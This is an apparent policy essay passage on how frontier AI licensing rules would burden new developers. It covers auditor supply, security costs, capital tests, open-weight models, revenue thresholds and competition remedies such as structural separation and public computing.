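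The usual test of an auditor's financial independence is hard to apply here. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees can raise doubts about the auditor's independence. Under a 10 per cent limit, an auditor whose clients all pay the same needs at least ten of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so a firm that audited nobody else would need all of them as clients. The firm could take on other kinds of work, or the authority could allow a higher limit, which *Frontier AI Auditing* considers.

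A shortage of assessors is likely to hurt newcomers most. Amuse on X points out that a company with $5 billion in revenue can keep an assessor on retainer. A start-up that needs one assessment has little to offer an assessor whose calendar is already full.

The FRONTIER Act would spare small companies part of this problem. According to the newsletter, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed assessor. Developers in the tier below would still need a yearly independent audit, and their auditors would probably compete for many of the same specialists. Security testers should be easier to find, because companies in other industries already pay specialists to try to break into their systems.

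### Security before the first customer

A developer needs good security as soon as it has a model worth stealing, which may be a year or more before it sells anything. Suppose, again with invented figures, that security costs $20 million at the start of each year and the first revenue arrives after three years. Investors who expect a return of 25 per cent a year will want about $95 million back for the $60 million they put in. An established developer can pay for the same security out of its sales.

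That is still small compared with a $1 billion training run. The timing is a bigger problem than the amount, because the start-up has to pay for security when it has least to show investors. Even with a restricted licence, it could not postpone that spending. Exempting small developers would be risky, because a foreign intelligence service can steal a model from a small company as easily as from a large one, and probably more easily.

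A new developer might buy security from the company that rents it computing power. An authority could inspect a data centre once and let every developer that trained there rely on the result, so each would have to secure only its own staff and systems. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing. A start-up might therefore have to buy its security from a company that also develops AI models.

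### Proof of money

A financial test can exclude a firm that could afford to meet every other licence condition. How much it burdens new developers depends on its purpose.

Under the American airline formula, a developer would need enough money to cover all its startup costs and three months' running costs. A developer that planned a $1 billion training run and expected to spend $400 million in its first year of operation would need $1.1 billion. It would have to raise most of that anyway, but investors often fund a start-up in stages, as it meets its targets, and this test would require the whole sum at the beginning.

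A test that required enough assets to cover the harm from a catastrophe would be far harsher. The invented example in the discussion of economic theory set the requirement at $37.5 billion. Anthropic could meet it, because Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* reports that only two companies outside banking had more cash at the end of June. A start-up would need more than 37 times the price of its training run, and almost all of that money would sit idle.

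A test of whether a developer could afford to stop might favour the start-up. Tom's Hardware counts about $800 billion in computing deals that Anthropic has signed or expects to sign. The five with the largest stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Press reports put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. From early 2027, it can cancel one of the five deals, worth about $37 billion a year, at 90 days' notice. The other four would still cost roughly as much as the company's revenue, before salaries. A developer with a tenth of Anthropic's cash and no long contracts could more easily obey an order to pause.

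### Developers who publish their weights

Ball notes that a developer that publishes a model's weights often cannot monitor how people use the model. It also cannot guarantee that its safeguards will stay in place, because a malicious user can remove them with very little computing power. A closed developer could pay to meet a monitoring condition, but for an open developer the same condition would amount to a ban, even with a discount or more time to comply.

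An open developer can still meet conditions that apply before release. Like a closed developer, it can test a model and keep the weights secure until the tests are finished. The tests matter more for an open developer because it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that once the weights are public, there is no company in which a supervisor can be embedded. They ask open developers to propose their own form of independent challenge.

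Revenue thresholds have the opposite effect, since a company that gives its model away may earn too little to reach them. It could then publish a very capable model under lighter rules than a company selling a weaker one. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the extra risk, but expected this might change with later models.

If a licence stopped open releases, companies that build products on free models would have fewer suppliers to choose from. Narechania and Sitaraman nevertheless consider open-source development an imperfect substitute for other competition. Someone who downloads a free model still needs chips to run it, and a few firms control their supply.

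### Would a licence protect the incumbents?

Critics suspect the leading companies' motives. Amuse on X cites a study by Joshua Levine for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that treats audits and impact assessments as natural places for regulatory capture. Amuse on X also reports that Vice President Vance was uneasy in September 2026 that frontier companies were the ones asking for rules. Asking for rules, as Altman did in 2023, is poor evidence of a company's motives either way.

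The newsletter compares a company earning $5 billion with "a lab of 12 engineers with a better training run", and argues that only the first can cope with the delay and paperwork. The comparison fails as an objection to the FRONTIER Act because, by the newsletter's own account, the heaviest duties would not apply to the small lab. A lab of 12 engineers that could pay for a frontier training run could also afford a light audit. The argument is stronger against a licence that every developer would need before training.

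Defenders point to those thresholds. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the bill, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill recognises "that not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" and focuses on a handful of companies. Defenders can also argue that computing is the larger barrier, since the assumed $30 million a year for compliance is only 3 per cent of the cost of a $1 billion run.

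That reply is more convincing about fees than about delay. A company that has raised $1 billion can pay for an audit, but it may not survive a six-month wait for a licence, and the size of its computing budget makes the wait more expensive.

Rejecting a licence requirement wouldn't by itself produce competition. Narechania and Sitaraman found that a few firms controlled the chips, cloud services and leading models in 2024, when no American law required a licence. They argue that the market's current structure may hold back innovation, and that rules can help companies further down the supply chain.

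### When a newcomer reaches the threshold

Exempting small firms postpones the burden until they grow. A company that crosses a $500 million revenue threshold takes on the same duties as Anthropic, whose revenue was about 90 times as large in mid-2026. The assumed $30 million cost would be 6 per cent of the newcomer's revenue, just as it began to compete with much larger firms.

How much this burden matters depends on how much of each extra dollar of revenue the newcomer keeps. If it keeps 66 cents, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, it needs about $45 million of extra revenue to cover the burden, which a fast-growing firm could earn within weeks. If it keeps only 2 cents, as Anthropic did a year earlier, it needs $1.5 billion. A firm in that position might hold back its sales, or split itself into separate companies if the law let it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* similarly argues that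 the high costs of the EU's rules encourage companies to follow the letter of the law while avoiding as much of it as they can.

A higher revenue threshold would reduce the relative cost. For a developer at the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $5 billion, the same $30 million is only 0.6 per cent of revenue. But more developers would then operate without a licensed assessor, including some with very capable models.

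Another weakness of compute thresholds is that they catch smaller firms over time. Ball warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will later cover many ordinary models, made by companies that may be unable to comply. A legislature could spare small firms by raising the threshold regularly, but this would also exempt models because they had become common, even if they were as dangerous as before.

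### Ways to lighten the burden

Increasing a developer's duties in steps would avoid a sudden jump in costs. For example, a developer might need a $600,000 audit once its revenue reached $500 million, a $1 million audit at $2 billion, and a $5 million continuous audit at $5 billion. Each audit would cost between 0.05 and 0.12 per cent of revenue at its threshold. Rosenbacke and colleagues would scale the rules to a model's capability instead, which follows the danger more closely but gives less relief to a small company with a powerful model. An authority could combine the two by basing security requirements on the model's capability, and reporting and audit requirements on the company's size.

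Sharing the cost would help a small company that needs strict supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators, mainly so that no company pays its own examiner. The fund could also charge each developer according to its spending on computing. If the fund needed $50 million a year, a developer responsible for 1 per cent of the industry's computing spending would pay $500,000. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect shared services to narrow the gap between large and small developers but not to close it, because each company still has to prepare its own evidence.

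The government could provide some services itself. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, that would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and created a testbed where public and private laboratories could work together on evaluating AI systems. Saxena reported that they later split the draft into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. If an evaluation cost $5 million, $100 million would pay for 20 a year, but only if CAISI spent the money on nothing else.

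Ball suggests that developers could also cut costs by sharing what they learn from safety research instead of duplicating it. Competition law makes direct cooperation between rivals risky, but a government agency or private supervisor could pass the information on. This would help a newcomer most, since it would otherwise have to rediscover defences its rivals have already built.

A deadline for the authority's decision would limit the cost of waiting, but the law must also specify what happens if the authority misses it. OpenAI's blueprint would let the developer release the model, which would reward a developer for submitting a confusing application, but automatic refusal would penalise it for the authority's delay. A fairer rule might allow one short extension, with written reasons and a quick appeal. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something similar for emergency orders, which would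 be brief unless an independent body extended them.

Deadlines achieve little if there are too few assessors. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the assessor market every year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence. Amuse on X calls this useful but late, because the first report would arrive after the shortage had formed. It proposes publishing assessors' waiting times and giving developers the right to take valid evidence to a new assessor, so that they wouldn't have to repeat a year's work. Congress could also delay the duty until enough assessors had qualified, but established developers might then have a reason to discourage new ones.

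Ball would make certification voluntary. Government would authorise several private bodies, which would compete on cost and method, and a developer that passed their checks would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of a model. A newcomer could start without certification and seek it when it could afford to. But the largest companies would probably join first, and would then face less legal risk than an uncertified start-up.

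### Competition rules beside safety rules

None of these remedies makes computing cheaper. Narechania and Sitaraman propose tools from the law on railways, telephone networks and other utilities, and they expect rules made in advance to work better than antitrust cases brought after the harm. Three of their tools bear directly on a new developer:

- Structural separation would stop a company from operating at certain levels of the industry at once, such as running a cloud service and selling its own AI models.
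- Nondiscrimination rules would make a cloud company offer rival developers the same terms as its own model-building division.
- A public option would give developers access to computing power that the government owned.

Equal terms would help a start-up that a cloud company was overcharging or refusing to serve, but not one that couldn't raise the $1 billion needed even at a fair price. Public computing could help such a start-up, but at current prices a government would have to spend heavily to support even one frontier developer.

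Cheaper access could also enable more companies to build dangerous models. A government that supplied the computing could require users to have good security, and could inspect its own data centre without waiting for the start-up to hire an assessor.
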